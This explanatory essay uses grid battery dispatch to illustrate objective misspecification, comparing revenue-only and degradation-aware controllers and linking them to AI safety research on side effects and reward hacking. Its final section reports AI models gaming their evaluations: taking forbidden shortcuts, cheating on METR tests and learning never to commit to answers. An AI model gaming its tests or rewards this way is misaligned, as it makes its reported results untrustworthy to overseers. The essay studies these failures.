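# Hidden long-run costs in optimization objectives: what battery dispatch shows about side effects

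## How a grid battery is controlled and what its objective can leave out

A grid battery takes electricity from the power network, stores it and returns it later. Software usually controls the timing, using electricity prices or forecasts of them to compute whether the battery should charge, discharge or rest in each period of the day. Power engineers call this series of decisions dispatch. The software needs an objective, a quantity to maximize, and the obvious choice is revenue. But use wears the battery out, which limits how long it can earn money. If the objective counts only revenue, the software will use up battery life for any sale that brings in slightly more than the electricity cost.

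This is a case of objective misspecification, in which an optimizer maximizes an objective that leaves out something its designers care about. The problem also concerns AI researchers, whose systems act in much messier settings. Batteries are a useful example because engineers have measured what the objective omits.

### A day of buying and selling

Arbitrage means buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. Mey and Comstock (2025) report in *Utility-scale batteries are more commonly used for price arbitrage* that 66% of US utility-scale battery capacity does some arbitrage and 41% is used mainly for arbitrage, according to what operators told the US Energy Information Administration. The next most common main use, at 24% of capacity, was frequency regulation, which uses small, fast adjustments to hold the grid at 60 cycles per second.

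The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the wholesale electricity market for most of the state. CAISO's *2024 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2025) describes a fleet of mostly four-hour batteries, meaning they can run at full power for four hours, that buy energy around midday, when solar power is plentiful, and sell it in the evening. Energy brought in nearly 82% of their market revenue in 2024. Operators at first favored regulation, partly because it avoided the deep cycles that degrade cells quickly. But the market needs a limited amount of regulation, and the fleet grew from about 500 megawatts in 2020 to 13,000 at the end of 2024, so a growing share of its capacity moved to arbitrage and deeper cycling.

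The hypothetical battery in CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) can charge or discharge at 100 megawatts (MW) and hold 400 megawatt-hours (MWh), or four hours at full power. Its round-trip efficiency is 85%, so it can sell 85 of every 100 MWh it buys and must buy 400 / 0.85, or about 471 MWh, to fill up from empty. Suppose electricity costs $20 per MWh at midday and $48 in the evening, with a smaller gap between $32 at night and $40 in the morning.

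| | Midday to evening | Night to morning |
|---|---|---|
| Energy bought | 470.6 MWh at $20 | 470.6 MWh at $32 |
| Cost of charging | $9,412 | $15,059 |
| Energy sold | 400 MWh at $48 | 400 MWh at $40 |
| Income from sales | $19,200 | $16,000 |
| Left over | $9,788 | $941 |

Losses set a threshold. The selling price has to exceed the buying price divided by 0.85, so electricity bought at $32 must fetch more than $37.65. The night cycle only just clears that bar. (These prices are invented, but the result is realistic. The midday cycle alone, repeated all year, would bring in about $36 per kilowatt of battery power, and CAISO found that real batteries in its area earned nearly $35 from energy in 2025.)

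A dispatch that maximizes revenue includes both cycles because the extra cycle adds $941. This raises the day's revenue by about a tenth but doubles the battery's use.

### The dispatch problem in its simplest form

Divide the planning period into steps of length $\Delta t$, say an hour each, and let $p_t$ be the price in step $t$. The software chooses a charging power $c_t$ and a discharging power $d_t$ for every step. The stored energy $s_t$ follows from those choices. With charging efficiency $\eta$, power limit $P$ and energy capacity $E$, the problem is

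$$\max \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\,(d_t - c_t)\,\Delta t$$

subject to

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + (\eta\, c_t - d_t)\,\Delta t,$$

$$0 \le c_t \le P, \qquad 0 \le d_t \le P, \qquad 0 \le s_t \le E.$$

The first line adds up sales and subtracts purchases. The second line, the energy balance, carries stored energy from one step to the next and applies all the losses to charging. The last line keeps power and stored energy within the battery's limits. For the battery above, $\eta$ is 0.85, $P$ is 100 MW and $E$ is 400 MWh. Some papers, such as *Control-Oriented Scenario Tree Construction through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), split the losses between charging and discharging, but little else changes.

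If the prices are known in advance, this is a linear program, meaning that the objective and all the limits are straight-line functions of the choices. Standard solvers find the best answer quickly, which helps to explain why the form is so common. Reniers, Mulder and colleagues (2017), in *Improving optimal control of grid-connected lithium-ion batteries*, call it the bucket model because it treats the battery as a container for energy. When they used a simple electrical circuit model instead, the optimization took over 1,000 times as long.

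Nothing in the lines above prevents the battery from charging and discharging in the same step, which no real battery can do. Prices sometimes fall below zero, so the owner is paid to consume, and the best solution can then be to do both at once and waste energy for pay. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) prevents this with on-off variables that allow only one of the two at a time, but modelers have to know about the problem to add them.

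The objective also leaves out degradation. The capacity $E$ is fixed, so the modeled battery holds as much energy after ten thousand cycles as on its first day. Current work often makes this omission explicitly. *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (2026), a study of how data centers affect electricity prices, optimizes batteries over a 168-hour week and states that the objective excludes degradation costs. CAISO sets the variable cost of cycling its hypothetical battery at $0 per MWh, while noting that most real operators probably account for such costs in their bids. This simplification is defensible for estimating how much money a market offers, but a controller that ran a real battery on the same objective would ignore the cost of wear.

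The omission is partly due to a division of labor among researchers. In *Advances in Battery Energy Storage Management*, Chundru, Rajakumar Deshpande and Gankov (2026) describe how control engineers worked on keeping the battery healthy while economists worked on market revenue with an idealized battery, and the two lines of research seldom interacted.

### How batteries age

Degradation is a lasting loss of performance, and for grid batteries, loss of capacity matters most. A 400 MWh battery that has lost a tenth of its capacity is full at 360 MWh. Its state of charge, the stored energy as a share of what the battery can currently hold, is then 100%.

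Much of the loss comes from a side reaction inside the lithium-ion cells. These cells work by moving lithium between two electrodes, one of them usually graphite. The reaction slowly builds a film on the graphite (the solid electrolyte interphase), and the lithium that goes into the film can no longer store charge. Reniers and colleagues note that the film grows both at rest and in use, and faster when the cell is hot, nearly full or charging at high power.

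Engineers separate calendar aging, which happens over time even when the battery is idle, from cycle aging, which charging and discharging cause. Xia, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *Lifetime Profit-Maximising Co-optimisation of Multi-Service Stacking for Battery Storage*, list time, state of charge and temperature as the main drivers of calendar aging. For cycle aging, they list temperature and how fast, how deeply and how much the battery cycles. The usual measure of use is the full equivalent cycle, an amount of charging and discharging that adds up to one complete charge and discharge, so two half-cycles count as one.

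Batteries lose capacity even at rest, through calendar aging. *Unlocking Extra Value from Grid Batteries Using Advanced Models* (Reniers, Mulder and Howey, 2020) estimates from laboratory data that a cell loses 0.00042% of its capacity for every hour it rests fully charged, and 0.0067% for every full cycle. About sixteen hours of resting fully charged therefore does as much damage as a full cycle. The revenue objective doesn't include this loss. If the price is equally low at ten in the morning and at two in the afternoon, the objective gives the same score to filling the battery early and to filling it just before the evening sale.

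Owners commonly retire a battery at 80% of its original capacity, the usual definition of end of life. According to Xia and colleagues, this threshold matches manufacturers' warranties and is near a "knee point" beyond which capacity tends to fall faster and safety risks rise. At a loss of 0.0067% per cycle, a battery would reach 80% after roughly 3,000 full cycles, or about eight years at one cycle a day and four years at two, ignoring calendar aging. The number of cycles depends heavily on the cell and the assumptions; the 2017 bucket model assumed 8,000.

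### Planning a few days at a time

Operators and researchers plan a battery's use over a rolling horizon. They plan a few days ahead, carry out the first day, then plan again from the battery's new state. *Depreciation Cost is a Poor Proxy for Revenue Lost to Aging* (Kumtepeli, Hesse and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why nobody plans a battery's whole life at once: the computation would be too large, and it would need decades of future data that do not exist.

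In the 2017 study, Reniers and colleagues planned two days at a time but used only the first day's plan. The objective gives no value to energy left in the battery at the end of the plan, so a one-day plan would sell as much as possible before midnight, however good the next day's prices were. Adding a second day gives the leftover energy a use. The researchers found that making the window longer than a day changed the outcome very little, which makes sense for buying and selling electricity because prices mostly repeat from one day to the next.

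Degradation reduces a battery's revenue over years, so a two-day plan leaves out most of the loss. The night cycle from the table removes 0.0067% of the 400 MWh battery's capacity, or about 27 kilowatt-hours. The battery has that much less to sell each later evening, which costs its owner about 66 cents at the example's prices. A two-day plan contains two evenings, so even with a perfect model of fading capacity, it would count a loss of only $1.31 against a gain of $941 and include the cycle every time. Over ten years, the loss comes to about $2,400. This estimate is rough because it assumes the same prices every day, doesn't discount later money, and leaves out the cost of retiring the battery sooner, but the cycle still loses money overall.

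In practice, a plan can omit even the $1.31. Kumtepeli and colleagues hold capacity fixed within each planning run and update it between runs, so the plan includes no fall in capacity. It can account for battery life only through a separate term in the objective, which their model includes.

Real markets optimize over even shorter periods. CAISO optimizes 24 hours in its day-ahead market, up to two hours in its 15-minute market and 65 minutes in its 5-minute market, and in the real-time markets only one interval of each plan is financially binding. Such short horizons can cause problems within a single day. When prices spike early, the software may discharge batteries too soon and leave them short of energy for the evening peak. In the summer of 2022, CAISO used a temporary rule to prevent this. On days when supply looked short, the software had to keep a minimum amount of energy in the batteries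 until the critical hours. Battery aging poses the same problem over a decade, but it is harder to notice because it doesn't cause a shortage that evening.

### Words for what is missing

A proxy objective is the objective an optimizer is given, which can differ from what its designers want. The battery's owner wants profit over the battery's whole life, but the software maximizes revenue over the next two days. The proxy is useful because these two goals often agree. Battery degradation is a side effect, meaning a consequence of optimizing that matters to someone but is absent from the objective.

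Designers can bring a side effect back in as a penalty, a cost term that they subtract from the objective:

$$\max \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\,(d_t - c_t)\,\Delta t \;-\; w\,Q,$$

where $Q$ is the capacity lost and $w$, the penalty weight, is the price put on each unit of it. With $w$ at an arbitrary $50 per kilowatt-hour, the night cycle carries a charge of about $1,340 and no longer pays. On a day when it would earn $3,000, it does. Leaving degradation out of the objective amounts to setting $w$ to zero.

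A constraint, by contrast, is a limit the solution must respect, however much it would gain by breaking it. The power and capacity limits in the dispatch problem are constraints, and so was CAISO's minimum charge. A cap of one cycle a day would rule out the night cycle at any price, including $941 and $3,000.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made "negative side effects" a named research problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as one of five practical problems for the field, though "low impact agents" had already been discussed informally. In their example, a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward depends only on the box. The night cycle fits well with their argument that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent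 may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task.

Amodei and colleagues argue that the designer should have told the robot to do its task within common-sense limits on what it may disturb, or perhaps to do the task while keeping side effects as small as it can. The first version is a constraint, and the second is close to a penalty. They distinguish side effects from reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole that satisfies its objective as written but defeats the purpose. A battery run for revenue alone has found no loophole, because it really does earn the money.

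The robot's designers can penalize breaking the vase if they think of it beforehand, but a room contains many things to break, and listing them all may not be feasible. The battery's owner mostly avoids this problem because degradation is one known physical quantity that anyone with a battery tester can measure. In their year-long experiment of 2020, Reniers and colleagues stopped once a month to fully charge and discharge each cell three times and measure its remaining capacity. The owner also bears most of the loss, which is a financial reason to look for it, and can change the objective without asking anyone else.

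## What a revenue-maximizing controller does to a real battery

In 2017 simulations by Reniers and colleagues, the best-case profit with a more realistic battery model was 175% higher than the profit with the simplest one. Nobody had yet confirmed gains of this kind on real batteries. The team then ran a year-long experiment on real cells, testing three dispatch plans and measuring what each earned and how much capacity it used up.

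### Three dispatch plans for six cells

The researchers tested 16 amp-hour lithium-ion cells in a room at 25 °C. Each cell had one graphite electrode and one nickel manganese cobalt oxide (NMC) electrode. A battery tester charged and discharged the cells according to plans the software had computed beforehand. The tester could run only six cells at once, so each of the three plans was tested on two cells. The researchers simulated the revenue by multiplying the measured power by 2014 prices from Belgium's day-ahead market, which sets a price for each hour of the following day.

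The software planned each two-day window using the actual prices. Real operators have to forecast at least some of these prices, so they would probably earn less than these cells did.

The first plan maximized revenue alone. It used the bucket model, and the cells could charge and discharge over their full range.

The second plan used the bucket model with a simple penalty for degradation, which depended on the energy passing through the cell and on peak power, but not on state of charge or time at rest. The researchers also kept these two cells between 10% and 90% of full charge, a common precaution. In *Degradation-aware optimal control of grid-connected lithium-ion batteries*, the doctoral thesis behind the experiment, Reniers (2020) considers this plan the closest to how most grid batteries ran at the time.

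The third plan used a physics-based model of the cell, including the film that grows on the graphite. Its penalty therefore depended on temperature and state of charge, and kept adding up while the cell was idle. These cells could operate over their full range. Both penalties priced lost capacity at €330 per kWh, roughly the cost of a battery pack in 2014.

### A year of revenue and degradation

The table gives the average for each pair of cells, with revenue per kWh of original capacity.

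| | Revenue only | Simple penalty | Physics-based penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity lost | 14.4% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Revenue | €11.7 | €9.4 | €11.0 |
| Full equivalent cycles | 1,431 | 387 | 623 |

The revenue-only cells earned the most, but only 6% more than the physics-based cells, and they lost more than eight times as much capacity. At the researchers' price of €330 per kWh, the damage came to about €48, while the cells earned less than €12.

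The software had the information to avoid this. The bucket model came with a degradation formula, which predicted that the revenue-only plan would reduce the battery's capacity by 11.9% over the year, but the objective didn't take that loss into account.

Two cells per plan is a small sample, though the pairs agreed closely. The revenue-only cells lost 14.9% and 14.0% of their capacity, the simple-penalty cells 2.4% and 2.5%, and the physics-based cells 1.8% and 1.6%. The gap between 14% and 2.5% is far too big to blame on one odd cell. The gap between 2.5% and 1.7% deserves more caution, especially because the tester malfunctioned early in the experiment. Reniers reports that it took about 461 days to collect 347 good days of data. Three times the tester ran the current in the wrong direction for a few days, and a firmware fault then stopped the experiment for weeks. The researchers removed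 the bad days from the revenue figures but couldn't undo their effect on the cells. After these early months the two penalized pairs had lost about the same capacity, roughly 0.4%, and their losses diverged only once the tester ran smoothly. Reniers thinks the final difference would probably have been larger without the interruptions.

### Revenue over a battery's whole life

To estimate revenue over a whole life, the researchers assumed that each cell would go on earning and losing capacity at the same yearly rate until it had lost 20%. If $R$ is the yearly revenue and $q$ the percentage of capacity lost per year, then

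$$\text{lifetime revenue} = R \times \frac{20}{q}.$$

This gives €76 per kWh over about eight years for the simple-penalty cells, and €129 over nearly twelve years for the physics-based cells. Reniers and colleagues don't give the figure for the revenue-only cells, but the same calculation, 11.7 × 20 / 14.4, gives about €16 over 1.4 years. The plan with the highest revenue per year earns by far the least over the battery's life. In later work from the same research group, Kumtepeli and colleagues describe this as the cost of overuse, a high rate of return over a short life.

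The €16 figure is the most reliable of the three, because the revenue-only cells had already lost 14 of the 20 percentage points when the experiment ended. The other two are extrapolated from one year of data to eight or twelve years, using 2014 prices throughout. Linear extrapolation may also overstate them if the cells soon reach their knee point, where capacity loss speeds up. Still, the simple-penalty cells would have to fail before the end of their second year to earn as little as €16. Discounting later revenue at 10% a year changes the three figures to roughly €15, €53 and €78, which keeps them in the same order.

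None of the three plans would have paid for a €330 battery at those prices. The exact lifetimes are also specific to NMC cells. The review *Aging aware operation of lithium-ion battery energy storage systems* (Collath, Tepe et al., 2022) reports that commercial lithium iron phosphate cells, another common type, tend to survive more cycles, so a revenue-only controller might take longer to wear them out.

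### How the cells spent their time

The revenue-only cells averaged about four full equivalent cycles a day. Prices changed every hour and the cells could fill up in an hour, so the controller charged them at full power in a cheap hour and discharged them at full power in an expensive one. Charging and discharging took up about 40% of the time. The cells spent the rest completely full or completely empty, since the objective did not penalize resting full.

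Many of those cycles earned very little. The revenue-only cells completed 1,044 more cycles than the simple-penalty cells and earned €2.30 more per kWh, or about 0.2 cents for each extra cycle. The simple-penalty cells averaged 2.4 cents per cycle. One reason is that the bucket model in this experiment had no energy losses, so any rise in price, however small, made cycling profitable in the model. With the 85% efficiency of CAISO's hypothetical battery, the software would have skipped the smallest price gaps, and the damage would probably have been somewhat less.

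The bucket model also overestimated revenue. It predicted €19.4 per kWh, but the cells earned €11.7. A real cell charging at high power reaches its maximum voltage before it is full, so the tester had to cut the power. The model leaves out voltage, so its prediction included revenue from energy that the cells never stored.

The simple-penalty cells also spent about 40% of the time charging or discharging, but usually at less than half the power. They rested at 10% or 90% of full charge.

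The physics-based cells were in use about 60% of the time, at around a third of full power on average, and their power dropped further as they filled. They often charged only partway, but charged completely on the few days when the price gap was large enough to justify the extra degradation. They almost always discharged fully before a long rest, which slowed their calendar aging.

### Why the simple penalty saved years but not cycles

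The simple penalty cut the yearly loss of capacity by more than 80%, but the loss for a given amount of use was about the same. After about 386 full equivalent cycles, the simple-penalty cells and the revenue-only cells had both lost about 2.5% of their capacity. The revenue-only cells reached that point in roughly three months of trading, while the simple-penalty cells took the whole year.

The penalty made the software skip the least profitable cycles, but it had no term for the aging that continued while the software waited for a better price. Fewer cycles in the year meant more hours of calendar aging per cycle. On one day the researchers examined, the revenue-only cell completed 0.8 of a full equivalent cycle ten hours before the simple-penalty cell did. They estimated that each cell had lost about the same capacity by the time it reached that point.

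Results from ordinary laboratory cycling fit this explanation. Reniers compares the simple-penalty cells with cells of the same type that had cycled steadily between 10% and 90% of full charge. The steadily cycled cells lost only about 1% over 380 cycles in at most 2,500 hours, while the simple-penalty cells lost almost 2.5% over a similar number of cycles spread across a year. So the simple-penalty cells probably had gentler cycles than the revenue-only cells, but the extra waiting canceled the benefit. If so, the close match between the two pairs is partly a coincidence and might not hold for other cells or prices.

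Reniers and colleagues conclude that a simple penalty can't increase the number of cycles a battery completes in its life, but their own extrapolation gives 1,980 cycles for the revenue-only cells and 3,150 for the simple-penalty cells. The conclusion and the extrapolation differ because the revenue-only cells degraded faster later in the year. They lost about 0.006% per cycle over the first 386 cycles and about 0.011% per cycle after that. The simple-penalty cells never got that far, so it is unknown whether their degradation would also have sped up.

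The physics-based cells improved on both measures. After 386 cycles they had lost only 0.6%, and the same extrapolation gives them 7,290 cycles. Because each cycle did less damage, smaller price gaps became worth trading on, so these cells completed about 60% more cycles than the simple-penalty cells and earned 17% more. Reniers takes this as evidence against the conventional idea that operators must always give up revenue to reduce degradation. A better model can improve both at once, although with any given model, pushing for more revenue still means losing more capacity.

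### Separating the penalty from the charge range

The simple-penalty cells differed from the revenue-only cells in having both a penalty and a narrower charge range, so the experiment alone can't show how much each contributed. Reniers's thesis helps separate the two effects by simulating a year of each plan over both ranges, using a more detailed degradation model than the optimizer used. The table shows capacity lost and revenue per kWh.

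| | Full range | 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket model, revenue only | 10.5%, €12.5 | 8.2%, €12.0 |
| Bucket model, simple penalty | 3.7%, €10.9 | 3.0%, €9.9 |
| Physics-based model, with penalty | 2.8%, €11.4 | 3.0%, €11.1 |
| Physics-based model, revenue only | 32.3%, €14.2 | 5.6%, €13.7 |

For the bucket model, the penalty cut the loss from 10.5% to 3.7% over the full range, and narrowing the range reduced it only slightly more, to 3.0%. These numbers are approximate, since the simulated revenue-only loss of 10.5% was well below the 14.4% the researchers measured.

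The charge range matters more when comparing the two penalized plans. In the simulated version of the experiment, the physics-based plan earned 15% more than the simple-penalty plan, but only 4% more when both could use the full range. Much of its extra revenue in the laboratory therefore probably came from its wider charge range. The wider range doesn't explain its advantage in degradation, which grew in the simulation when both plans had the full range.

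The researchers never ran the controller in the last row of the table, which had the better battery model but no penalty, on real cells. Reniers and colleagues write that they left it out because its outcomes were very similar to those of the revenue-only bucket model. That is hard to reconcile with the thesis, where it earns 14% more than the bucket model over the full range and destroys about three times as much capacity, nearly a third of the battery's total in one year. Reniers explains that the better model could fill the cell to the very top, which brought in slightly more money but was very bad for the cell. As the cell lost capacity, the same plan kept it near full for longer, which made it lose capacity faster. The bucket model's plans usually hit the voltage limit before the cell was full, so its errors kept the battery out of the range where it ages fastest.

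## Why an optimizer uses up what its objective omits

In Reniers's simulations, the unpenalized controller did more damage with the better battery model. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) explain in general terms why an optimizer uses up what its objective leaves out. They model a person who gives a robot an incomplete objective and prove that, under certain conditions, the robot eventually makes the person worse off without limit.

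### Many attributes and one budget

The person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. The attributes share limited resources, so past some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another. The person can't list every attribute, so the robot's proxy objective includes only some of them.

A state of the world is a list of $L$ numerical attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. True utility $U(s)$ and resource cost $C(s)$ both rise with every attribute. Only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible. Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value, $b_i$. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes and does not depend on the rest. The robot changes the state gradually and eventually raises the proxy to its highest possible value.

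Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, which the example represents by capping the sum of the four values' squares at 100. True utility is highest, at 20, when every attribute is 5. But well-being is very hard to measure, and the designers' proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. Maximizing the proxy raises those two to about 7.1 each and leaves the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. In the researchers' simulation, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting point. This happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

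### When the loss has no limit

If the robot ever settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Using up an omitted attribute doesn't always reduce utility. If utility is the sum of two attributes, and each unit taken from the omitted one adds a unit to the other, the robot can drain the omitted attribute forever without changing the total.

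The result changes when losses hurt more as they mount. Let both attributes start at zero and trade one for one as before, but let true utility be

$$U = -2^{-s_1} - 2^{-s_2},$$

so that each unit lost from an attribute doubles the harm. The proxy names only $s_1$ and equals $-2^{-s_1}$. If the robot moves ten units from $s_2$ to $s_1$, the proxy improves from −1 to about −0.001, while true utility falls from −2 to about −1,024. The proxy can always improve a little more, so the robot stops only at the floor of $s_2$.

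In general, the theorem requires that for every utility level $u$, the possible states with utility of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded (compact) set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. The plain sum fails this test because utility can stay at or above $u$ however lopsided the split becomes. When the condition holds, then for any $u$, however low, optimizing the proxy drives utility to $u$ or below, provided that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

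The proof uses the same swap. Because the acceptable states form a compact set, one of them has the highest proxy score. If the floor is low enough, a little of an omitted attribute can be traded from that state for more of a named one. The new state scores higher than every acceptable state, so it can't be acceptable. An optimizer that pushes the proxy to its limit must also pass the highest acceptable score, and its utility is then below $u$. The argument doesn't depend on how the optimizer works, so a different algorithm doesn't help.

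Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the condition is necessary. Where it fails, they can construct a proxy that rises to its limit while utility keeps returning to $u$ or better. Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition in many cases: as an attribute rises, each further unit of resources spent on it adds less utility, and eventually almost none. (The formal version also requires utility and cost to be sums with a separate term for each attribute, and the cost of raising an attribute to stay above some minimum.)

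### Holding attributes fixed or changing the proxy

One remedy is to make the robot's instructions cover the full state of the world by requiring it to keep every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility, as long as the proxy values the attributes it includes correctly. Impact measures attempt this, but it is hard to make a robot hold fixed a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

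Alternatively, the person can keep updating the proxy. This guarantees nothing with a worst-case robot, because it might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a named one. The only safe choice then is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes from the omitted attributes only what the named ones can use. The person names the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, so small changes improve true utility. The person then names new attributes before the robot goes too far. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the person's reactions and doesn't interfere with the updates.

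The two remedies together reach the best possible state if the person keeps naming the attributes that add the most and the least utility per unit of resources while the robot holds everything else fixed. Neither remedy alone is sure to reach it.

### A battery with two attributes

For the 400 MWh battery in the earlier example, the two attributes are this year's revenue and the battery's remaining life, counted in cycles. The midday cycle earns $9,788 and the night cycle $941. We assume that the battery lasts 3,000 cycles no matter how often it runs, keeps its full capacity until then, and faces the same prices every day.

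| | One cycle a day | Two cycles a day |
|---|---|---|
| This year's revenue | $3.57 million | $3.92 million |
| Cycles left after a year | 2,635 | 2,270 |
| Years until worn out | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| Revenue over whole life | $29.4 million | $16.1 million |

The proxy includes only this year's revenue, so the controller runs both cycles every day. The second daily cycle brings in about $340,000 more this year but uses up 365 cycles, each of which could have earned $9,788 on a later day. Over the battery's life, the owner loses $13.3 million, or 45% of the revenue from running one cycle a day. Discounting later revenue at 10% a year narrows the gap, with one cycle a day earning about $20.4 million and two earning $13.3 million. Calendar aging would narrow it further because batteries degrade even when idle.

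The remedies do not work equally well for batteries. A requirement to keep remaining life fixed would forbid every cycle, and it would be impossible to meet anyway because batteries age even at rest. Updating the proxy is more promising if the owner checks the battery often enough. In the year-long experiment, monthly tests would have revealed the revenue-only cells' losses early, while an owner who first checked at the end of the year would have found a 14% loss.

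### Where the battery departs from the model

The theorem allows unlimited harm, but a battery's degradation is bounded. Remaining life can't fall below zero, so apart from accidents such as fires, the owner can lose at most the battery and what it would have earned. The controller can also trade only so much battery life for revenue, because it skips any cycle whose price gap doesn't cover the energy losses, and a four-hour battery can fit in fewer than three full cycles a day. After a year of maximizing revenue, the battery in the example still has three-quarters of its life left.

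A more important difference is that the two attributes aren't really separate. The owner values remaining life because it brings in revenue later, so planning further ahead can account for it without a separate term in the objective. In the example, any plan shorter than 1,500 days includes every night cycle, because the battery outlasts the plan. A longer plan has to ration the battery's 3,000 cycles, so it drops some night cycles, and a 3,000-day plan drops them all. The owner's error is therefore partly that the plan covers too short a period.

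A short planning horizon is only part of the problem, because a longer plan helps only if the model includes battery aging. If the model treats capacity as fixed, the software would run both cycles whether it planned over two days or ten years. Other side effects don't reduce later reward. The box-moving robot described by Amodei and colleagues would break the vase however far ahead it planned, unless the broken vase got in the way of later boxes.

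### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimizing a proxy could make things worse at all. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Write $V(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

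$$V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad V_{\text{true}}(\pi') < V_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward. The definition covers both omissions and loopholes, which Amodei and colleagues treated separately. This year's revenue is a hackable proxy for lifetime revenue, since running two cycles a day earns more this year but less over the battery's life.

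Some omissions are harmless. Suppose a cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no set of clean rooms scores higher on it while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth more to the owner. Skalse and colleagues' rule of thumb is that an omission is safe if everything left out matters less in total than any single thing included. Omitting a battery's remaining life fails this test.

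The cleaning robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but if an agent can also randomize, almost no proxy is safe. Suppose a proxy is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best on both measures and another is worst on both. An agent could toss a weighted coin at the start and follow the best policy on heads and the worst on tails. For any other policy, one coin weight gives the same expected true reward and one gives the same expected proxy reward. If these two weights differed, a coin weighted between them would beat the policy on one measure and lose to it on the other, which is hacking. The weights must therefore agree, so the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to agents that randomize separately at each step, and to sets containing only nearly optimal policies. But if the agent can choose only from a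 finite list of policies, some imperfect but safe proxy always exists.

This is a strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A dishwashing agent's proxy counts as hackable if some policy would leave the dishes dirty and solve climate change, even though there is no practical risk of the agent finding such a policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser test for proxies that tend to rise and fall with the true reward under some baseline policy. Under this test, as stated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a proxy is hackable if optimizing it gives less true reward than the baseline did. Revenue alone is also hackable by this definition if the baseline is the simple-penalty plan from the battery experiment, because that plan would earn far more over the battery's life.

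### Whether more capable optimizers do more harm

A hackable proxy causes trouble only once an optimizer finds policies that exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether stronger agents find such policies more often. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings, mainly varying the size of the agents' neural networks. For five of the nine proxies, agents with larger networks earned lower true reward. In four of those five, the drop was abrupt, as the agent switched to a different kind of behavior.

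In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small neural networks let the cars they controlled merge onto the highway. Larger networks kept those cars and their passengers waiting on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down.

Two of the five proxies omitted a cost entirely, as the battery's did. The proxy for an agent setting pandemic restrictions had no term for political cost, and larger networks imposed restrictions before the public could see any reason for them. The proxy for an agent giving insulin had no term for money. Larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall, even with fewer emergency visits. This counts as a failure because Pan and colleagues defined the true reward from the viewpoint of a patient who can't easily pay. A richer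 patient might prefer the larger network.

The pattern had exceptions. In one video game, the true reward was points, and the proxy rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and also earned more points.

Those agents were small networks trained from scratch. For current language models, Rogero (2026) concludes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that more capable models exploit their scoring in more sophisticated ways, but finds mixed evidence on whether they do so more often.

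Training seems to explain part of the disagreement. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited its instructions more often, by 32% to 170%. In *SimHack* (2026), the same starting model hacked much more after some training recipes than after others.

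Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step computer tasks with shortcuts available. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, about 88%, but Opus took a forbidden shortcut in none of its runs and o3 in 11.8%, so capability alone can't account for the difference. On harder versions of the tasks, with the same shortcuts available, shortcut rates rose for all 13 models, to 1.2% for Opus and 19.6% for o3.

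METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026), enough to make its measurements unreliable. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Its estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

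Most of these cases involve loopholes. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a case much closer to the battery. A small language model answered legal questions for a reward based on surface features of the text, with no penalty for failing to commit to an answer. The paper proves that never committing is the best policy under such a reward, and training moved the model toward that policy. The share of responses in the required answer format fell by 79 percentage points, which accounts for the whole drop in accuracy.

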